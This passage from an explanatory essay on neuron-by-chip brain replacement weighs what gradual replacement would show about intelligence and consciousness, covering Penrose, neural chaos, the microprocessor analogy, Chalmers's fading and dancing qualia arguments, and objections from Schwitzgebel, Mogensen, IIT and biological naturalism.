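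Penrose accepted in the same reply that people might reason by an algorithm they can't know, or by one whose role they can't recognise. He called these "logical possibilities" but found them implausible, partly because natural selection would not have favoured an algorithm for advanced mathematics in our ancestors. His doubt is reasonable, but it's much weaker than a proof. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* likewise concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show the mind to be non-mechanical, and Koellner notes that Gödel himself didn't claim they did.

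Penrose is also talking about an ideal mathematician, whose mistakes can all be corrected in principle. A replacement brain only has to match a real person, who makes plenty of mistakes and proves a limited number of theorems in a lifetime.

If neurons relied on something no program can compute, models of them should keep failing even after researchers had included every ordinary mechanism. Existing models don't yet include them all. The fly model's failure with Usnea, for instance, is probably because it leaves out neuropeptides.

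### A copy that takes a different path

A more ordinary difficulty is that a brain may be extremely sensitive to small differences. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues studied this in a detailed simulation of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex. They saved the circuit's state, then restarted it twice with different random noise in its synapses and ion channels. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as they did between unrelated runs.

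Synapses are the main source of this noise, because they often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. For one type of connection in the cortex, the chance of release is about 50% in a brain slice and perhaps 10% in a living animal. But the circuit can diverge without continuing noise. When Nolte and colleagues removed all the randomness and gave one neuron a single extra spike, the activity still ended up completely different, though it took longer.

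So one wrong spike from one chip could make a copied brain's activity diverge from the original's. But a living brain's activity would also change if somebody could rewind it one second and let it run again, because different synapses would fail to release transmitter. As with a single neuron, the copy only needs to behave as the original might have.

Turing (1950) made a similar point when he considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He compared the computer with a differential analyser, a machine that works with continuously varying quantities and so gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will answer when asked for the value of π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. A questioner would find it very hard to tell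 the two machines apart.

For a person, the right probabilities depend on the situation. Suppose a chess player opens 60% of her games with the king's pawn and the rest with the queen's pawn. If her copy opens with the queen's pawn in a game where she would have moved the king's pawn, that difference is not an error. But something has gone wrong if the copy never opens with the king's pawn in a hundred games, or if it starts losing to beginners.

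Input still constrains what two brains do after they have diverged. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, weak signals from the thalamus briefly overcame the chaos and made the cells fire at reliable times, to within a millisecond. A copy's idle thoughts could differ from the original's, but it would still have to respond properly when someone called its name.

### From a few cells to billions

A fault that is harmless in a few chips can be disastrous in all of them. Suppose that each spike in a network triggers 0.95 further spikes on average. One spike from outside then leads to

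1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 spikes

before the activity dies away. Now suppose that engineers install chips whose outgoing signals are all slightly too strong:

| Cells replaced | Excess strength | Further spikes per spike | Total from one spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 0.95006 | 20.02 |
| all | 3% | 0.9785 | 47 |
| all | 6% | 1.007 | grows without limit |

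Nobody would notice the fault if one cell in a thousand were replaced, but if all of them were, the activity would keep growing until something stopped it, rather like a seizure. The animal experiments replaced so few cells that the living ones could easily have hidden such an error.

The errors don't have to add up like this, because independent errors would mostly cancel and chips can correct the errors they share. If each chip compared its firing rate with a target and removed half of its excess strength every minute, an excess of 6% would shrink to less than 0.1% in six minutes.

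If every chip were switched on at once, runaway activity would spread within seconds, before the correction could stop it. But if the engineers replaced 1% of the cells at a time and let each batch settle, the total would never rise much above 20.2.

Real brains have more protection than this simple network. Inhibitory cells react to extra activity within milliseconds, and living neurons adjust their own sensitivity over longer periods. Neighbouring cells can also correct errors, as the lobster cells did on a small scale when they pulled an inaccurate electronic neuron back into step. Still, a replaced brain would need chips that also do this correcting, since eventually no living neighbours would be left to do it.

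### Reproducing a brain without understanding it

If all of this worked, it would show that processors can support intelligence, but it might not explain how. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated the difference with the MOS 6502, a chip used in early computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. With this map, they could simulate the chip perfectly and run classic video games on the simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games as the chip's behaviours and studied the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

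"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing a chip's transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that only that game happened to need. A researcher who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

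Other transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The chip also had rhythms resembling brain waves, which differed between regions and revealed little about how it handled information. None of the methods showed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and changes some stored numbers accordingly, which is what engineering students learn about such a chip.

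The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while the games were starting. A wider range of programs might have revealed more. But even with complete data and a perfect working copy, they couldn't explain how the chip worked.

Somebody could build a perfect copy of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, transistor by transistor, without knowing that it adds numbers. In the same way, engineers could copy a person's brain cell by cell without knowing why that person is good at chess. The microprocessor example counts against an idea mentioned in their paper, that we would understand a brain region once we could describe its inputs, outputs and workings well enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

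A copy would make the brain much easier to study. Researchers could save the copy's state, restart it as often as they liked and silence any cell, as Nolte and colleagues could with their simulated circuit.

### Copied brains and other AI

The replacement argument applies only to copies of brains. A copied brain would be intelligent because each of its parts would do the work of a neuron in an intelligent person. A language model also runs on processors, but so do devices that aren't intelligent, such as washing machines. Its units don't do the work of anyone's neurons, and the strengths of their connections come from training on text, so any evidence that it is intelligent has to come from what it can do.

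The case that AI systems can be intelligent doesn't depend on the replacement argument either, since some have done well at chess and mathematics without copying a brain. By 1990, the chess computer Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, and Penrose remarked that such machines relied far more on extensive calculation than human players do. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

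These successes make it less plausible that difficult mathematics depends on physics that no program can simulate. They don't refute Penrose, because a program can find many difficult proofs and still be unable to do everything a mathematician can.

A failed replacement could mean different things for AI, depending on why it failed. If chips couldn't take over from neurons because they handled neuropeptides badly, or because Cao is right about silicon, that would be no reason to doubt a language model, which doesn't have to work like a neuron. If the chips failed because neurons do something that no program can compute, as Penrose believes, the same limit would apply to every program, whether or not it copied a brain.

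## What replacement would show about consciousness

Suppose chips have replaced every neuron in Dave's brain and he behaves exactly as before. He still complains of headaches and takes aspirin, but the chips might be producing this behavior without any pain. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) examines what he considers perhaps the strongest argument that Dave would still feel pain. The argument concerns the stages of replacement when Dave's brain is part neurons and part chips.

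Zenon Pylyshyn described this kind of replacement in a 1980 commentary on John Searle's claim that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. In his scenario, chips replace more and more of a person's brain cells, and each chip has the same input–output function as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn asked whether the person would keep talking but stop meaning anything by the words. In 1995 Chalmers used a similar scenario to argue about conscious experience.

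### The argument from fading experience

Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if their parts have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs. The parts must also be in corresponding states, since otherwise a sleeping person would count as a functional isomorph of the same person awake. The description of a system must be detailed enough to determine how it would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough. He argues that a functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience, whatever it is made of.

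Suppose that Dave is watching a noisy basketball game with players in bright red shirts. The first argument then goes like this:

1. Assume, in order to refute it, that a silicon isomorph of Dave has no experience at all. Call this isomorph Robot.
2. Engineers could turn Dave into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time, and the system at every stage would be an isomorph of Dave.
3. Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in between, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
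4. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because a single neuron can't make the difference between rich experience and none.
5. It doesn't fade either. If it did, there would be a half-replaced person, Joe, who sees a faint pink and insists that the shirts are bright red. Joe would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. The assumption is therefore false, and Robot is conscious.

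A premise of the argument is that the chips are equivalent to neurons. If silicon can't do a neuron's work, as Cao suspects, no silicon isomorph of Dave could exist, and the principle wouldn't apply to silicon.

Chalmers argues that the laws of nature rule out an unconscious isomorph, but he accepts that one may be logically possible because the idea involves no obvious contradiction. Being able to conceive of a universe without relativity is likewise no evidence against Einstein's theory. Chalmers presents his conclusion as the most plausible one, since nobody can strictly prove even that other people are conscious.

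The replacement steps do not depend on silicon. One could replace Dave's neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then gradually combine their jobs until one person did all the work using written records. By the same reasoning, that system would also see the red shirts. Ned Block thought it absurd that the population of China, suitably organised, would have a mind of its own. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 100 billion neurons have one.

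### The argument from dancing experience

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red. The fading argument can't exclude this, because a half-replaced person who saw some colour in between could still be right about how vivid it was and how it differed from other colours. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument:

1. Assume that Dave sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue.
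2. Consider the stages at which chips make up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the brain. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably.
3. Take the tenth of the brain that differs between those two stages. Install a silicon copy of it beside the living circuit, with a switch that determines which of the two is connected.
4. Each flip of the switch then changes the colour the person sees.
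5. The two circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the person never notices, even while staring at an apple and watching for a change.
6. It is extremely implausible that anyone could miss this, so the isomorph sees red.

The switched part has to be fairly small. If it were half the brain, one could say the switch creates a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the new one. The argument also doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, such as between two dark reds. And it doesn't directly cover a copy that runs at a different speed. A simulation 120 times slower than life, like the one from Fudan University, couldn't exchange signals with living neurons. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change the colour someone experiences.

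He adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functions stay much the same. If the brain's material could affect experience without affecting function, the colours we experience might be switching all the time without our noticing. Chalmers originally considered the dancing argument stronger than the fading one, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading argument.

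### Sudden loss and silent horror

In a self-published draft, *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides disputes the claim that experience couldn't vanish suddenly. He imagines a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts fibre by fibre. Nothing much happens until one last cut sends the vase to the floor.

Small changes can have sudden effects, as when a rope breaks because each cut puts more load on the remaining fibres until they can't carry it. In Dave's brain, however, each replacement leaves the signals between cells unchanged. If his experience vanished with the forty-billionth chip, nothing else about the brain's activity would change at that moment. The laws of nature would have to connect experience directly to the number of neurons left, regardless of what those neurons were doing. That is possible, but the rope example doesn't make it more likely.

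Searle suggested in 1992 that experience might shrink while behaviour stayed the same, and that the person would know it. In his example, doctors hold up something red, and the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Such a patient is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says about it.

Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have in Dave, where they support thoughts about basketball, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. The patient would therefore have to panic without any difference in the brain's activity. This is a good reply to the idea of a trapped patient, but it doesn't rule out a Joe whose experience fades while he calmly believes that it hasn't.

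### Can anyone trust Joe?

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as Dave's. Block objects that if Joe's introspection is wildly wrong, it is malfunctioning. Saying that it must be working properly because it has the same functional organisation as Dave's assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute.

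Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that silicon can support experience. They already distrust Robot when it says it sees bright red, or they wouldn't need an argument. If the replacement runs from Dave at stage 0 to Robot at stage 100, they also have no reason to trust the system at stage 99, which is nearly all silicon and says the same things as Robot. They could extend their trust in Dave forwards or their distrust of Robot backwards, and the argument gives them no reason to trust what the system says at the stages where experience might be fading.

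Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose one part of the brain checks on experience by exchanging signals with the visual areas. If chips replace the visual areas, that part receives exactly the signals that living tissue would have sent, so Joe concludes that he sees red whether or not he does. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight will call a red tree green if a device in front of the tree turns the red light green. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced areas would have the same problem. So does the dancing argument, because the switch also leaves those signals unchanged.

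This objection seems right, and it removes much of the fading argument's force for anyone who starts out doubtful. Doubters still have to accept that Dave complains of a headache because it hurts, while Robot complains in the same words for reasons unrelated to pain. Schwitzgebel, who agrees with the argument's conclusion but not its reasoning, grants that it would be more elegant if Dave, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct.

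### The chip test

In 2019, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed using replacement to test whether chips can support consciousness. In her chip test, a person has parts of the brain replaced with chips and then introspects. If experience seems as vivid as before, the chips support consciousness, and if it seems to dwindle, they don't.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the chip test has an "audience problem", because anyone worried enough about the chips to want the test should also doubt what the person says after receiving them.

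A favourable result would prove little about consciousness. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that chips support experience. A person with perfect chips will say that nothing has changed whether or not chips support experience, so hearing this should leave the estimate at 40%.

An unfavourable result would mainly be evidence about the engineering. If the patient says that colours look washed out, the chips have changed what the patient says, so they aren't perfect copies of the neurons. That would be a good reason to stop the operation, but it wouldn't show that a better copy made of the same material would lack experience.

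The same reasoning applies to the switch in the dancing qualia argument. Chalmers writes that a person who tried it would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But he also says there is no point in doing the experiment, because we already know the result. Since both sides predict that result with certainty, it can't favour either of them.

Aides argues that a real switch might be noticeable. If the brain is partly random, the living circuit and its silicon copy will soon behave slightly differently. Switching between them could then produce a sequence of activity that neither would have produced alone, like a film made of alternate frames from two different films. Nolte and colleagues' simulated circuit diverged from its own rerun within 20 milliseconds, so a person might well feel a jolt. But switching between two living copies of the circuit would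 cause the same jolt, so the jolt wouldn't be evidence against silicon.

### Experience with vague boundaries

Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading of consciousness. He starts from the biological theory that an experience is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. On this theory, a silicon system with the same pattern isn't conscious, just as a clear, drinkable liquid made of other molecules isn't water.

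The phrase "brain activity" is vague, because no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. Suppose any cut-off between 30% and 70% chips would be an acceptable way to define "brain" precisely. At 20% chips, Dave definitely has his original experience, and at 80% he definitely has none. At 40% he has it according to three-quarters of the acceptable cut-offs, and at 60% according to a quarter of them. Between 30% and 70%, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is conscious.

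However, Joe never definitely sees a faint pink at any stage. If he has any experience at all, it is the original bright red. He is therefore never in the implausible position of being definitely conscious but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

Chalmers and several other philosophers think that a system must either have some experience, however dim, or have none, with no borderline cases. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe in, because humans evolved from single cells by many small steps.

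Mogensen also considers the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, one particular chip does end the experience suddenly. He compares this to writing a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, more faintly each time. The socks described don't get paler as the pencil marks fade, and the sentence keeps its full meaning until there is no sentence left. Similarly, brain activity might gradually degrade as a vehicle for experience while the experience stayed vivid until it ended.

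The order of replacement is a harder problem for him. Suppose engineers replace all of Joe's visual neurons and leave the rest alone. If experience is brain activity, we would expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep his hearing. He would then definitely be conscious, but he would be blind while feeling sure that he could see.

To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern uniting many parts. Replacing the visual neurons then can't remove sight alone, but only make it less clear whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. He argues that ordinary blindness after an injury is different because the remaining neurons then form a complete pattern that contains no visual information.

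Theories on which consciousness involves sharing information across the whole brain give holism some support. Victor Lamme's theory, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, counts against holism. But if Lamme is right, people could have experiences that the parts of the brain used for introspection never register, which would weaken the fading argument in a different way.

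Mogensen says he is undecided about holism, and he doesn't claim to have refuted Chalmers. He concludes that we should be less confident that AI systems can be conscious, but doesn't say by how much. His reply shows that someone who already identifies experience with brain activity can keep that view without accepting the implausible account of Joe, but it isn't a reason to adopt the view. It also has the awkward consequence that if Joe complains of a headache when half his neurons have been replaced by chips, there may be no fact about whether he is in pain.

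### Parts that only replay a recording

A different objection replaces neurons with parts that do even less than chips. Suppose researchers record every signal that each of Dave's neurons sends during ten seconds of the game. They then return his brain to its starting state and repeat those ten seconds exactly, but replace some of his neurons with "players", which ignore their inputs and send the recorded signals at the recorded times.

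However many neurons are replaced by players, the same signals arrive at the same moments and Dave says the same words. If it is implausible that his experience could fade without his noticing when chips replace his neurons, it may seem just as implausible with players. But once the last neuron is gone, all that is left is a recording spread over 86 billion parts, and few people would accept that it sees anything.

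Chalmers can answer that the players aren't functionally equivalent to neurons. If the ball hit Dave in the face after five seconds, his neurons would respond, but the players would keep playing the recording. Chalmers could add that a brain half full of players isn't rational, because half of it wouldn't respond to new evidence.

This answer makes experience depend on what the parts would have done in other circumstances. Campero and colleagues discuss why that seems odd. Consciousness presumably depends on what actually happens in the brain. Anaesthetics, for example, presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. During those ten seconds, the players send the same signals as the neurons.

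Yet the recording lacks the actual causal links between cells. In Dave's brain, one cell's spike helps cause the next cell's spike, whereas each player produces its spikes from a stored schedule, whatever its neighbours do. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make a related point about Olympia, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Olympia has extra equipment that would respond to different inputs but sits idle during the actual run. They argue that a system's ability to respond differently counts only if it belongs to parts that are helping to produce the present state. A neuron meets this condition, and so does a chip that calculates its output, but a player doesn't.

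The objection therefore doesn't defeat the replacement argument, but it shows that the right spikes aren't enough, even for a functionalist. The fixed stimulation patterns used in the hippocampal patients were also recordings in this sense.

### Theories on which function isn't enough

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. The measure of this is a quantity called Φ (phi), and under the theory a system whose Φ is zero isn't conscious.

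Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks, each made of three on–off units. All three networks count inputs, respond after every eighth one, and pass through a cycle of eight internal states, but their units are connected differently. The first network has a high Φ, the second has a lower one, and the third has a Φ of zero because it splits into two smaller systems. On this theory, the networks differ in consciousness even though they do the same thing.

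A network whose signals only move forward also has a Φ of zero. Such a network can reproduce any input–output function, so according to IIT an unconscious system could behave just like a conscious one and report the same headaches. Supporters of IIT therefore have to accept the separation between experience and behaviour that Chalmers finds implausible.

Some proponents of integrated information theory argue that conventional computers can't be conscious whatever program they run. According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a computer can perform all the same functions as another system without having the same experience. Simulated neurons may be richly connected in the program, but they affect one another only through the computer's hardware, such as a processor that handles them one after another. Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, depends on the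 physical connections in that hardware.

If IIT is correct, a single computer that simulates Dave's brain might differ greatly in consciousness from 86 billion separate chips wired together like his neurons. The separate chips would copy the connections between cells, but each would still be a conventional processor inside. One would have to calculate Φ for the actual circuits to know what the theory implies about them.

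Kanai and Ma question how IIT's supporters choose the units for that calculation. They suggest that a computer's natural units may be combinations of hardware parts rather than individual parts. They also question IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, a simulated brain might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the hardware was doing. They don't claim to have disproved the rule.

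Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. Searle connected consciousness with the causal powers of neurons, and Anil Seth (2025) emphasises metabolism and how organisms maintain themselves. A biological naturalist can go further than Cao and Godfrey-Smith and say that a silicon brain would feel nothing even if it did everything a living brain does, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet.

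In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend the more radical view that experience is a basic feature of reality and that a conscious subject must be a living body that maintains itself. They distinguish how things feel from the process of living through them. Someone who loses a toe under anaesthetic feels nothing but, in their sense, still undergoes an experience. They add that if a machine had feelings without being alive, we would need a word other than "consciousness" for those feelings.

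Part of their conclusion is therefore a matter of definition, which doesn't settle whether Robot's headache hurts. Gradual replacement is also awkward for views of this kind, because Robot might still have Dave's heart, lungs and liver. Its body would then be alive and maintaining itself while its brain was not. Anyone who holds such a view has to specify which parts of a person need to be alive, and why.

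Functionalists reply to the storm comparison that simulating some things does reproduce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. Kanai and Ma argue that a biological naturalist has to say what metabolism contributes to consciousness. If its contribution is something it does, another material might do the same, and if no other material can, their own criterion implies that the artificial brain fails. A biological naturalist could reply that some things are defined by what they are made of, as water is. To persuade others, they would need evidence that experience is defined by its material too.

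### Which structure a chip would have to preserve

If consciousness does depend on organisation, it matters how much of the organisation a replacement has to copy. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a tiny machine that has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every tick, x takes y's old value, while y becomes 1 if x's old value differs from the input and 0 if it doesn't. The output is x. The last column of this example shows what happens if somebody holds y at 0:

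| Tick | Input | x | y | x with y held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A lookup table could produce the same outputs, 0, 0, 1, 0, but nothing in it corresponds to y, so nobody could hold y at 0. A long chain of parts, with a new x and y for every tick, could also produce them, but getting the result in the last column would require interfering with every y in the chain separately. Kanai and Ma conclude that neither the table nor the chain has the machine's internal structure.

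They propose that an artificial system has the structure of a brain only if interfering with its inner parts has effects that match those of interfering with the brain's. If consciousness depends only on this structure, then the artificial system is conscious whenever the brain is. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The argument leaves open whether consciousness depends only on structure.

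Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, add that the structure must not depend on how an observer labels it. Campero and colleagues give an example of a computation that does depend on labels. A device puts out 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means 1, but "or" if 5 volts means 0. The voltages behave the same way in both cases. Ma and Kanai argue that only facts that don't depend on labels, such as how the voltages behave, could matter to consciousness, but they leave it to other theories to say which of these facts do.

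Whether a chip preserves a neuron's causal structure depends on the level of detail. At the level of whole cells, a chip running the small memory-based model does so fairly well, because it sends nearly the right spikes and silencing it would affect other cells much as silencing the neuron would. But the model's 20 or so memory units don't correspond one by one to the neuron's branches, so there may be no way to silence the equivalent of a single branch in the chip. If experience depends on events within dendrites, a chip could pass every test on its spikes and still lack something experience depends on. Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine behaviour, which may be less than is necessary for consciousness.

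### What implants add

People with cochlear implants or PRIMA remain conscious and describe what they hear or see, but their devices replace only sense cells. Their reports are good evidence that artificial signals can lead to experience when they reach a living brain. Searle and a supporter of IIT could both accept this without changing their minds, because neither thinks that experience takes place in the ear or the retina.

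The hippocampal devices didn't replace any of the patients' own neurons, and nobody has yet described how it feels to have electronics in place of part of the cortex. Even replacing a million neurons would affect only about 0.001% of the neurons in the brain, and if the patient noticed nothing afterwards, that result would fit every theory discussed here. Replacing a million neurons in the right place might matter more. For example, colour vision may depend largely on one small area.

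Suppose surgeons replace that area with chips and the patient says red looks the same as ever. This would be excellent evidence that the device works, because the functions it has to preserve include calling things red, matching shades and remembering yesterday's colours. It wouldn't show that the patient still sees red, for the same reason that the chip test can't. Putting the living tissue back wouldn't settle the question either, because the chips would have sent the same signals to the parts of the brain that store memories, and the patient would remember seeing red throughout.

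Patients' reports are more useful when a device is imperfect. People with new cochlear implants notice that speech sounds mechanical. If a patient with a visual chip said that colours looked dull until engineers added a response to dopamine, that would suggest the dopamine response matters for seeing colour. A series of such cases could show how much of a neuron's function a replacement has to copy, but not whether a complete copy would be conscious.

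Researchers could also gather evidence from living brains by comparing neural activity when people see an image with activity when their brains process an image without their noticing. If the difference matched Φ much better than it matched, say, information sharing across the brain, IIT would gain support, and there would be more reason to doubt that conventional computers can be conscious. Results that favoured information sharing would strengthen the case that they can. This evidence is indirect, because every brain studied is made of neurons, so the material never varies. And if some property of neurons had no effect on what people said or did, no experiment that relied on their reports could reveal whether it mattered to consciousness.

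Schwitzgebel has another argument that doesn't depend on reports. The universe probably contains many intelligent species, with bodies built in very different ways. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. This is a reason to expect that more than one material can support consciousness. But all of those species might be alive, in which case Seth could accept the argument and still doubt that chips can support consciousness.
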